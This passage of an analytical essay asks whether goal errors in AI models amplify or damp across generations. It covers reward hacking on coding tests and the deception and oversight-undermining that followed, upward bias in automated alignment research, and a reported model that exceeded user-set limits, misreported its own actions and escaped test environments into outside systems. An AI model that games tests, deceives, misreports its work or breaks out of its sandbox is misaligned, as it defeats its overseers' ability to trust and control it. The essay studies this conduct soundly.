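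The theorem shows that a bad solution exists, but not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both keep rising, which leaves room for real improvement. They worried more about training that caps the KL divergence at a fixed level. Their reassuring results for light tails depend on the assumption that error and quality are independent, which seems untrue in practice.

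The tail therefore matters when the reward has no practical upper limit and the optimiser is strong enough to reach extreme values. A pass-or-fail coding test caps the reward, but models can still pass it by cheating. When Wang and colleagues trained models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks, the models showed no broad misalignment on the main evaluation, but they deceived more and undermined oversight more often.

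The same weakness affects automated alignment research. Chen and colleagues warn that the agents' best score is biased upward because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy results. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise followed a bell curve, the winner's measured score would exceed its true score by about 2.6 standard errors through luck. More varied targets help, as methods generalised when tuned to several benchmarks but not when tuned to one.

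### Measuring goal errors

The parallel with climate is weakest on measurement. Climate sensitivity is measured in degrees and software efficiency in doublings, but goal error has no agreed scale, and the value of k depends on the scale. If the error measures 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive generations, each increase is twice the last, so k is 2 and the error is running away. On a logarithmic scale, the same errors rise in equal steps, so k is 1. On a scale with a maximum, such as the share of answers that a judge calls misaligned, the measured error must eventually level off.

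A single misalignment rate also misses much of what changes. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the standard eight questions. On the kind of misconduct where each pair differed most, the typical gap was 0.28 on a scale whose worst value is 1. Fine-tuning on one dataset of wrong mathematics produced a standard rate of zero but raised deception by 0.31, so a developer who tracked only the standard rate would have missed the change.

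None of the studies discussed here measured k over several generations of real models. There are estimates of r and s for the capability loop, though they are wide, but no comparable estimates for goal errors. The claim that goal errors amplify is therefore weaker than the same claim about capability, and the evidence so far fits damping at least as well. When developers build one model from another, they add new data, test the result and retrain it when it fails, and the experiments show that this works on known faults.

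OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of this correction. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model completed complex tasks better than its predecessor but was worse at staying within the limits that users set. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it also behaved more deceptively and sometimes misreported its own actions.

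The fault may have come from an imperfect target. OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", stopping before a task is finished, and a model trained to push through obstacles may also exceed its permissions. OpenAI had not established the cause when it announced the decision. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope.

The tests caught a regression that occurred despite the model's greater capability, and OpenAI acted on the result at some commercial cost. But a release test can't prevent harm that models do before release. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI's agents had already broken out of test environments and into outside systems, including Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment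 and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. It plans to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model and train them with rewards for the correct behaviour. Their test results will show whether the fault carries over, if OpenAI publishes them. It has not published detailed results for GPT-6.1 Astra.
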